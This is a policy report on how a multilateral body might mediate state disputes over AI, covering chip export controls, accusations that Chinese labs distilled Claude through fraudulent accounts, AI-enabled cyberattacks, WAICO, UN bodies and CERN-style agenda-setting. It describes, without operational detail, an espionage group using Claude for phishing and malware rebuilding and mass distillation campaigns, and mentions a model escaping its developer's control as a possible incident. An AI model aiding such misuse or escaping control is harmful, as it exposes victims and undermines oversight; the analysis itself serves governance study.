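# Mediating international disputes over AI: what a multilateral body with an agenda-setting mandate would need

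## What do states dispute about AI, and what can a third party do about it?

States disagree about who may have artificial intelligence (AI), how a rival acquired it, and who is responsible for the damage it causes. The most prominent disputes are between the United States and China. No international court or agency has clear authority to settle these disputes, so governments mostly argue them at press conferences and act on them through national laws.

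One proposal is a multilateral AI organisation that a coalition of states would found, fund and govern. The coalition would give it an agenda-setting mandate, which is legal authority to decide which research questions and projects the members take up, and in what order. The coalition would also ask it to mediate disputes between states over AI. How hard that is depends on what the dispute is about.

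Much of the difficulty comes from the fact that AI is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. The chips that train a model to read X-rays can train another to find holes in a foreign ministry's network. So a buyer's assurance that it only wants the chips for hospitals may be sincere and still reassure nobody. Governments usually respond with an export control, a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The exporting state writes the list and decides on the licence, and the buyer's government has no vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), put the American position in dual-use terms: Washington wants the world to adopt US technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and wants to keep sensitive technology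 away from anyone who would use it against US national security. (The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs the US controls.)

### Five kinds of dispute

States have roughly five kinds of disputes over AI: access to chips and computing power, copying a model by training on its outputs, alleged breach of a commitment, harm that crosses a border, and how to share the costs and benefits of joint research. A single dispute often involves more than one of these.

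The most familiar dispute is over access to chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported a November 2026 rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban by renting computing power in third countries. China challenged an earlier set of chip controls at the World Trade Organization in 2022.

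The November rule also led to a dispute over whether the US had broken a promise. China's commerce ministry said that US practices departed from a consensus between the two heads of state, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This complaint is separate from whether the control is unfair or unwise. To judge it, an outsider would need to know what the two presidents agreed, and would have very little to interpret unless both delegations signed the same text.

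Anthropic reported the clearest recent case of cross-border harm in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It described an espionage group that used its Claude models to run phishing campaigns and to rebuild malware whenever security software caught it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic judged its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The suspected attacker, the victims and Anthropic were in different countries, and Anthropic held much of the evidence.

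Unlike that case, some attacks have no identified suspect, and a government cannot take anyone to mediation before it knows whom to accuse. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its online export-permit system on 25 November 2026. The government linked the breach to AI-enabled tools but did not identify the attackers (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline*). In Britain, even the role of AI was unclear. Andy Burnham confirmed that AI was used in an attack on the welfare department, but Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested it (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

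There has been no prominent dispute over joint AI research yet, probably because states have pooled so little frontier work. Disputes in other sciences give a fair idea of what to expect. The partners in ITER, the international fusion reactor, were deadlocked for about eighteen months over whether to build it in France or Japan. Japan gave way in 2005 in return for a generous share of the posts and contracts.

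### The distillation quarrel

In the dispute about copying, the two sides disagree about the facts and about whether the facts would matter. Distillation, the kind of copying at issue, means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the strong model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. It can do this through one account or several thousand, without access to the strong model's files.

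In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate method, and that laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objected to the fraud, the scale and the breach of its terms of service. It traced the accounts through internet addresses and the technical details attached to each request. In Moonshot's case, those details matched the public profiles of senior staff. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

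Governments joined the dispute in July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing US technology to build its new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He said that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model allegedly copied, on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in two weeks. This is a good argument against the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5. However, it does not answer the older charge about other Claude models, and a laboratory can add copied material in the last stage of training, which usually takes far less time than the rest. Several outside experts whom Shen cited argued instead that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

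On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and wrote that the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This turned a complaint about customers breaking the terms of service into a complaint against a state. Anthropic's figures had also grown. In its September threat report, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and said that Moonshot had secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training. OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of the month, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

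The parts of Beijing's response were somewhat at odds. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but defended distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the charge. They also note the ministry's claim in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) covered that claim at the time.

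Most of the numbers come from the accusers' own logs, and no neutral examiner has published a check of them. The agencies' advisory also dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the copied models, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. This discrepancy hardly clears DeepSeek, but an independent inquiry would ask about it early. The best outside evidence is in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. These documents make a flat denial hard to maintain, but they are weaker evidence of how much any one laboratory took or what Beijing knew.

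Distillation may have mattered commercially. One unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed part of the delay in Z.AI's next flagship model on better American defences against it.

Fact-finding could settle at most half of this dispute. Even if a trusted inquiry confirmed every figure, the states would still lack an agreed rule that makes the conduct wrongful between them, because terms of service bind customers, not governments.

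### The ladder of methods

Article 33 of the United Nations Charter requires the parties to any dispute that could endanger international peace and security to seek a solution by peaceful means of their own choice, and it lists the main ones. Good offices, which diplomats have long used, is not listed but falls under the Article's "other peaceful means".

| Method | What the third party does | Who controls the outcome | Does it bind? |
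|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | There is no third party | The disputing states | Only if they conclude an agreement |
| Good offices | Gets the sides talking, without proposing terms | The disputing states | No |
| Mediation | Proposes terms that the sides are free to refuse | The disputing states | No |
| Fact-finding ("enquiry" in the Charter) | Establishes what happened, without deciding who must do what | The inquirers control the findings, the states what follows | Only if the states agreed to accept the findings |
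| Conciliation | A commission studies the facts and the law and recommends a settlement | The disputing states | As a rule, no |
| Arbitration | Judges whom the sides help to choose decide that one case | The judges, within the question put to them | Yes |
| Adjudication | A standing court or tribunal decides | The court | Yes |

States give up more control with each method down this table, but they need not try the methods in order, and a non-binding one can be enough to settle a dispute. In 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia agreed to an international commission of inquiry. The commissioners found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. A similar inquiry could help settle an AI incident when the cause is unclear and the suspected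 party is embarrassed.

States do not always obey binding decisions. Arbitrators awarded Chile the disputed islands of the Beagle Channel in 1977, but Argentina rejected the award, and the two countries nearly went to war the next year. The Pope's mediators had no power to impose a settlement, but they brought the two countries to a treaty in 1984.

An international court also needs the consent of the states in a dispute. A state can consent in advance, which gives the court compulsory jurisdiction, meaning authority to hear a case without fresh consent from the accused state. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. Unless a treaty between them provides otherwise, a distillation case could reach that court only if both governments agreed.

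### Why states do not settle

Both sides lose from these disputes. Chinese laboratories run short of computing power, and American chipmakers lose customers. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when a deal could leave both better off. The same question arises here, and his reasoning applies reasonably well.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and A loses *a* and B loses *b* from the fighting, whoever wins. A can expect *p* − *a* from a fight, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Both therefore do better with any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. If *p* is 0.6 and each state would lose 0.1 by fighting, that range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Such a range exists whenever fighting causes losses, so we still need to explain why states fail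 to settle within it.

Fearon's first answer is hidden information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose B wrongly believes that A's chance of winning is 0.3. B then expects 0.6 from a fight and will not let A have more than 0.4, while A will not take less than 0.5. A could tell B the truth, but B has no reason to believe it, because a weak A would say the same thing.

The other answer is that states cannot trust each other's promises. Say the two settle on 0.6 for A, and everyone knows that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 next year. A will then expect 0.7 from a fight and will want to reopen the deal. B can see this coming, and may prefer a fight now even though neither side is hiding anything. (Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, but doubted that they explain much, since states can usually pay each other compensation.)

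A dispute over licences is less severe than a war, and it can last for years while the parties keep talking and trading, but the two obstacles also appear in AI disputes. A laboratory knows what it trained on, but its accuser does not. The accuser knows how good its detection is and has good reason to keep that quiet, because copiers can learn to evade a published method. Promises are also hard to rely on, since a state that buys chips for civilian research can turn them to military work after delivery, and a state that promises to keep granting licences can later stop.

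A mediator can help when parties hide information from each other. It can examine each side's evidence in confidence, share only its conclusions with the other, and discover that their positions overlap without making either side reveal its position first. But as the political scientist Andrew Kydd pointed out in 2003, a mediator who cares only about peace has a motive to distort the truth to get it, and the parties know that. Technical fact-finders who can test a claim themselves are in a stronger position than a go-between who can only pass it on.

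When states don't trust each other's promises, they need more than talk. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements, and its account of the START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arms shows why. Under START I, a joint commission of diplomats, officers and engineers met several times a year and resolved disputes by consensus. It was backed by short-notice inspections, satellites, and inspectors who watched certain sites around the clock. The later New START treaty had a similar commission, but Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. This was not a misunderstanding that a mediator could have cleared up. Inspection can reveal that a state has broken its word, but only enforcement, or the loss of something the state values, penalizes it for doing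 so.

### Where a research agenda comes in

The choice of research projects affects both obstacles. If American and Chinese scientists jointly built and tested a method for telling whether one model had learned from another's outputs, the next accusation could rest on a test both governments had accepted instead of logs that only Anthropic can read. Joint work on tracing AI-enabled attacks would help a country in Canada's position in the same way. Agreed methods make it harder for states to bluff about the facts, though they do not settle who owes what.

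The body's agenda also determines which states gain. Wasil and colleagues found that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help their members with peaceful uses of the technology, partly to encourage states to join. If a state would hate to lose what the body's projects give it, its promises become a little easier to believe. But the gains will be uneven, because research on locating chips mostly helps the states that restrict them, while research on making capable models with fewer chips mostly helps the states that cannot buy them. Setting the agenda therefore affects the bargaining over chips before any government has filed a complaint.

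## Which international bodies could set an AI agenda or hear an AI dispute today?

No international body today can both direct AI research and hear the disputes that divide the United States and China. Some have a mandate on AI but no dispute procedure, while others have a workable procedure but can use it only if both sides agree. It helps to compare them by which states belong, what the members may decide together, whether they can direct research, and whether a state can bring them a dispute.

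### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The closest thing to an agenda-setting body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who has analysed the agreement, adds Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most members of the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN.

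At the end of July, eight more states signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to China's state broadcaster (央视新闻, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, and the United States is not among them.

According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement sets four purposes. Members are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, cooperate in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it, and deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help them build skills, coordinate their development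 strategies, rules and technical standards, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. It is also to cooperate with other international organisations and promote convergence with the UN's work on AI governance.

The civilian limit would cause problems in a dispute over chips. The United States defends its chip controls on national-security grounds, so if it joined WAICO, it could respond to any complaint by arguing that the chips have military uses and the matter is therefore outside WAICO's remit. It is not currently a member, so it does not have to respond to complaints there.

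WAICO has two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, with regard to fair geographical distribution, but the agreement doesn't define the chairperson's powers. The Council may also create subsidiary bodies, which probably allows it to set up a research institute or a fund and choose what it works on. The Council has much less authority over its members' own research. The functions in Article 3 are to coordinate and encourage, and none of them obliges a ministry or a laboratory to change its plans. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could one day produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. That may be possible, but members would first have to accept that the Council can bind them, and a list of cooperative functions is weak evidence that it can.

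WAICO's income will determine how much research it could pay for. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten contribution classes and another for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. These conditions would not rule out a donation from Alibaba or Moonshot, which would look awkward if WAICO had to examine a complaint about either company. A member can leave on a year's notice but still owes any unpaid contributions.

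The Council decides by consensus if it can. If every effort at consensus fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if only 20 vote, a proposal needs 14 votes. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and if only 26 vote, a proposal needs 18 votes, which is less than half the membership. If all 38 vote, it needs 26 votes, so any 13 members can block it. No state has a veto, including China.

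Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes with 29 members and one vote if WAICO has only three. Those numbers would be enough only if a member attended but abstained and if the Council follows the usual practice of not counting abstentions.

The case of three members is realistic because, under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China ratified first, on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision by the standing committee of its legislature that contains no reservation (全国人大常委会, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had then signed a decree accepting the agreement. The decree instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify China. No third ratification appears to have followed by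 early December, so WAICO probably does not yet exist in law.

States that ratify early will have a lot of influence, because the Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations and fix the scale of contributions. China, Russia and one other state could settle all of this before any other signatory had a vote. With three members, two make a quorum, and if both vote, both must agree. Magliveras also worries that WAICO's future will be in doubt if membership does not grow well beyond three.

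Magliveras describes no procedure for disputes, and Article 3 does not list mediation among WAICO's functions. Founding treaties often contain a clause on disagreements about their meaning. If WAICO's agreement has one, it would help members who disagree over, say, an unpaid contribution, but it would not by itself give WAICO authority over a refused chip licence or an accusation of distillation. The Council or the Secretariat could still offer good offices to two members who both wanted them, since that takes little formal power.

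Western criticism of WAICO is mostly about Chinese control. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out alone. Magliveras also cites A. Basu, who suggested in a May 2026 piece for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that China will use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN. Magliveras expects some states never to join, and gives the European Union as an example because it already has its own binding AI rules.

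Supporters answer that the existing arrangements leave out most of the world. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (经济日报, 2026), a commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily, argues that governance lags behind the technology and is badly fragmented, and that developing countries have far too little say. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, says that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

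The complaint about representation is fair against small Western-led groups but much weaker against the UN, where all these countries already have seats. The voting rule does not give China control of WAICO. If China dominates the organization, it will be because it hosts the Secretariat, helped write the early rules, and supplies most of the models and computing power that the other members hope to get. Their dependence on China for models and computing power would be hard to remove by amending the agreement, since no other signatory trains frontier models.

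### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

Nearly every state belongs to the UN, but the UN's AI bodies can decide very little. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for two of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The experts assess existing research and write an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. They cannot commission research or tell a government what to fund.

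A panel of this kind can still influence what scientists study. In 2015 governments asked the UN's climate panel for a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. There was fairly little research on the question then, but climate scientists produced many new studies in time for the panel to assess them. If the AI panel reported that nobody had a reliable test for distillation, some laboratories would probably try to develop one, and some funders would probably support the work. But researchers would be free to ignore the panel, so this influence is much weaker than an agenda-setting mandate.

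The Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, held its first session in July 2026. Governments can use it to compare policies and air complaints, and its co-chairs write a summary at the end. It cannot rule on complaints, and governments can ignore what they hear there.

Magliveras is scathing about this, and writes that nobody at the UN was even discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Since then, on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres has called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will decide how hard to press for it. The call does not oblige governments to act, and the framework will exist only if they negotiate it.

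The UN's older institutions are more useful for handling a dispute than its AI bodies. The Secretary-General can offer good offices in any dispute, including one over AI, without a new mandate. The Security Council can recommend terms of settlement under the Charter. However, the United States and China are permanent members with a veto, and Council members have seldom followed the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from such votes.

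### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue includes both countries involved in the distillation and chip disputes but no third party, so they can resolve disagreements there only by negotiating with each other.

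The presidents returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

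The two governments have put a commitment of this kind in writing before. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was narrow, but a mediator would have had matching wording to work from. The "joint guardrails" of 2026 have no such wording and could lead to the same kind of quarrel as the November chip rule.

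For the incident channel to be useful, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident. A criminal gang's use of AI against a hospital might qualify, and so might a model that escapes its developer's control, but China would be unlikely to accept that a mass distillation campaign does. They would also need to decide how soon one side must warn the other, which office responds, and what evidence it must hand over. Trump's remarks and China's summary of the Shenzhen talks don't settle any of this.

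Even a well-designed communication channel works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Talks on AI can also lapse without either side ending them. American and Chinese officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, issued no joint statement, and did not hold a second round before the Biden administration left office.

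### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Unlike WAICO's agreement as Magliveras describes it, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024) has a dispute clause. (The Council of Europe is the 46-member human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union.) Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention's meaning or application must seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They may turn to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states that have joined, which can help them reach a friendly settlement. The clause gives no court or tribunal the power to decide the case.

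That clause would not cover most of these disputes anyway. The convention protects people from abuses of AI and does not regulate who may buy chips or copy a model. It excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet made available for use, and it gives the conference no authority to direct research.

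The convention has also been slow to take effect. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, in September 2024. But when Magliveras wrote, in the weeks or months after the Shanghai ceremony, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. Georgia has signed both this convention and WAICO's agreement, so governments do not have to see the two as rivals.

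### Mediation in Hong Kong and arbitration in The Hague

A state that wants a third party's help with an AI dispute can already turn to a general mediation body. The International Organization for Mediation opened in Hong Kong in October 2025, after China and 32 other states signed its founding convention that May. It can mediate disputes between states, disputes between a state and a foreign company or citizen, and international commercial disputes between private parties. In principle, it could handle the distillation dispute either as a complaint by the United States against China or as one by Anthropic against Alibaba.

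The International Organization for Mediation needs the consent of every party to a dispute, and membership alone does not commit a state to mediate any particular case. It is a plausible place for two WAICO members to settle a dispute over, for example, the costs of a shared data centre. Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos are among the states that have signed the founding treaties of both organisations. The United States has not joined and is unlikely to take a complaint about Chinese companies to an organisation that China initiated and hosts.

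The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague has an advantage because the United States and China both belong to it. It works more as an office that helps states set up tribunals for particular cases than as a court. States created it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where they also drew up the rules for commissions of inquiry that Britain and Russia used over the fishing-boat incident of 1904. It still offers procedures for fact-finding and conciliation as well as arbitration.

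It also has some experience with technical secrets. Its 2011 rules for disputes over outer space provide for a list of scientific experts and let a tribunal appoint a confidentiality adviser, who can examine sensitive material and report on it without showing it to the other side. An inquiry into Anthropic's detection logs would need a similar arrangement.

The Permanent Court also needs the parties' consent, and a state that consented in an earlier treaty may still not cooperate. The Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for compulsory arbitration, and the Permanent Court served as registry. China refused to take part and rejected the award in 2016. Trade complaints can go to the World Trade Organization, as China's did in 2022.

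### The Paris Call

The newest arrangement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

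The Paris Call benefits from including companies, because they often detect an incident first, as Anthropic did with the espionage and distillation campaigns. A shared alert could also help a government that, like Canada, has identified an attack but has no suspect. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" gives signatories wide discretion to decline a test, so it would be hard to prove that anyone had broken it. As a declaration, it has no power to direct its signatories' research or decide a dispute between them.

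| Arrangement | Who belongs | What it may decide | Can it direct research? | Can it hear a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China and Russia but not the United States; probably not yet in force | Its budget, projects and subsidiary bodies, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | Probably its own projects; it can only coordinate its members' research | It has no known procedure for AI disputes |
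| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | The content of its reports | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing binding | No | No, though states can air complaints |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Whatever both accept | Only through projects both accept | The two can negotiate, without a third party |
| Council of Europe convention | European and some other states; no ratifications when Magliveras wrote | Recommendations on how to apply the convention | No | Once in force, its conference can assist a friendly settlement |
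| International Organization for Mediation | China and other states, without the United States | Its own rules; the parties decide on any settlement | No | Yes, through mediation, if all parties consent |
| Permanent Court of Arbitration | More than 120 states, including the United States and China | Its own administration; tribunals decide the cases | No | Yes, if the parties consent, case by case or by treaty |
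| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, without the United States or China | Nothing binding | No | No |

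## What powers does a body need to set a research agenda?

To set a research agenda, a body needs some control over what its members vote on. It also needs money, staff, computing power and access to AI models to carry out what they choose. WAICO's Council can probably choose projects of its own, but it can only coordinate and encourage the research that members do at home. Two older organisations, CERN (the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva) and ITER (the fusion reactor in the south of France), went much further. Plans for an international AI laboratory often follow the example of one or both.

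### Proposing, blocking and ordering

"Agenda-setting" covers three separate powers: proposing a project, keeping a proposal off the table, and fixing the order of the votes.

The power to propose is strongest when only one party has it and members cannot amend the proposal, as Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose the body spends €20 million a year on a project, the member with the middle view wants to spend €50 million, and every member prefers budgets closer to its own ideal. The current budget is €30 million below the middle member's ideal, so that member will accept any increase up to €80 million, as will every member that wants to spend more. A secretariat that wants a large budget can propose just under €80 million and win, although a majority would have preferred €50 million. If members can amend the proposal, one of them will suggest €50 million and the secretariat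 will lose its advantage.

At CERN this power belongs largely to the Director-General. CERN's *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* requires the Director-General to send the Council detailed estimates for the next year by 1 September, and the Council decides whether to approve them.

A chair who can decline to schedule a proposal can in practice veto it without a majority, and no government has to vote against it in public.

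The order of votes matters when majority preferences are circular. Suppose three members must choose one project: a test for distillation (A), a method of tracing AI-enabled attacks (B), or capable models that need fewer chips (C). Member 1 ranks them A, B, C; member 2 ranks them B, C, A; and member 3 ranks them C, A, B. Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each project therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

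If the members vote on two projects first and then put the winner against the third, the chair can pick the result by picking the first pair:

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if members vote honestly | Winner if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A against C | C | B |
| B against C | B against A | A | C |
| A against C | C against B | B | A |

If members vote honestly, the project held back for the second vote always wins. The last column is for members who foresee the second vote. In the first row, member 1 sees that A would lose to C, member 1's least favourite, so it votes for B in the first vote. B wins that vote and then beats C. The chair can still choose the winner, but must correctly predict how the members will vote. Choosing the winner is easier for a chair who can block proposals. If the chair blocks C, A beats B in a single vote.

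This has worked in practice. In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott designed the agenda for a flying club's vote on which aircraft to buy, and the club chose the fleet the two men wanted.

Such circles do not arise if members disagree only about how much to spend, because the middle member's choice then beats every alternative. But research projects differ in subject, cost, location and who gains from them, which makes a circle more likely. A founding treaty can limit the chair's advantage fairly easily, for example by letting any three members force a proposal onto the agenda and by drawing the order of votes by lot. A lottery stops one government from making the choice alone, though it won't produce a better choice of project.

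### Who pays, and in what form

A body that sets a research agenda needs funding that does not depend on donors liking each item. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, makes contributions compulsory. Every three years the Council sets each member's share according to its average net national income. The Council can cap a member's share of a programme's cost and reduce a poorer member's contribution. A state normally loses its vote if it owes more than its dues for the current and previous year combined.

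Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council, however much it pays. The budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members that vote. A new programme needs two-thirds of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against it. States can stay out of programmes they dislike, but every member must take part in at least one from CERN's basic list. The Council can also require states that join a programme to stay for a minimum period, with a ceiling on spending during that time. This gives the laboratory some security without requiring an open-ended financial commitment from governments.

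The right to stay out of a project gives a large contributor influence beyond its vote. In 1968, Britain declined to join CERN's planned new accelerator. It reversed that decision in 1970, after the project's leader, John Adams, redesigned the machine to be cheaper and to use CERN's existing site.

Donors can set the agenda of a body that relies on voluntary contributions. By the early 2020s, compulsory dues covered less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget, and donors had earmarked most of the rest. Polio could be well funded while less popular work lacked money. In 2022 the members agreed to raise their dues in stages.

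The European Commission now relies on voluntary support for part of its AI research. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported on RAISE, a scheme in which companies and foundations pledge models, computing time, data or training to researchers. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to commit. Their help may be very useful, but the donors decide what to offer.

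An endowment saves a body from having to appeal for money every year, but it can lose value. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) gave the example of the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation, which is funded mainly by interest on an endowment that the two governments had not increased since 1984. The foundation called the rising cost of research its greatest challenge.

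ITER's members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) deliver roughly nine-tenths of their contributions as components instead of cash. Each member has its own agency, which orders parts mostly from its own industry. Governments like this because the money stays at home and their engineers learn to build a fusion reactor. They even divided single components such as the reactor's vacuum vessel, for which Europe is making five sections and South Korea four. When the first sections arrived, their edges did not match closely enough for the planned welding.

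ITER originally planned to start the machine in 2016. In 2024 its managers presented a new plan in which research begins in 2034, at an extra cost of about €5 billion. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and the project would probably have run late anyway because nobody had built such a machine before. But the Director-General also had to deal with faults through seven agencies whose contracts ITER did not control.

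An AI laboratory could have the same problem if one member supplied ageing chips, another supplied cloud credits that worked only in its own data centres, and a third sent data in a format nobody else used. Contributions in kind are safest when the body can refuse them or demand cash instead.

### Staff, chips and models

A body without its own staff has to ask national laboratories to do the work, and the directors of those laboratories answer to their own ministries. CERN's Council appoints its staff on the Director-General's recommendation, and staff members are not allowed to take instructions from any government.

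The Global Partnership on AI had no such capacity. Zhang and colleagues noted, when it was a forum of 25 members, that it did not conduct AI research itself. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI professor Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens argue for a single centre with long-term public funding. They worry that governments will spread computers across Europe and call the result a CERN for AI.

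A single site also makes computing power more useful. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is much easier inside one data centre than between several countries. Without guaranteed computing time, the body's scientists would have to wait behind other users or design their research around whatever capacity was spare.

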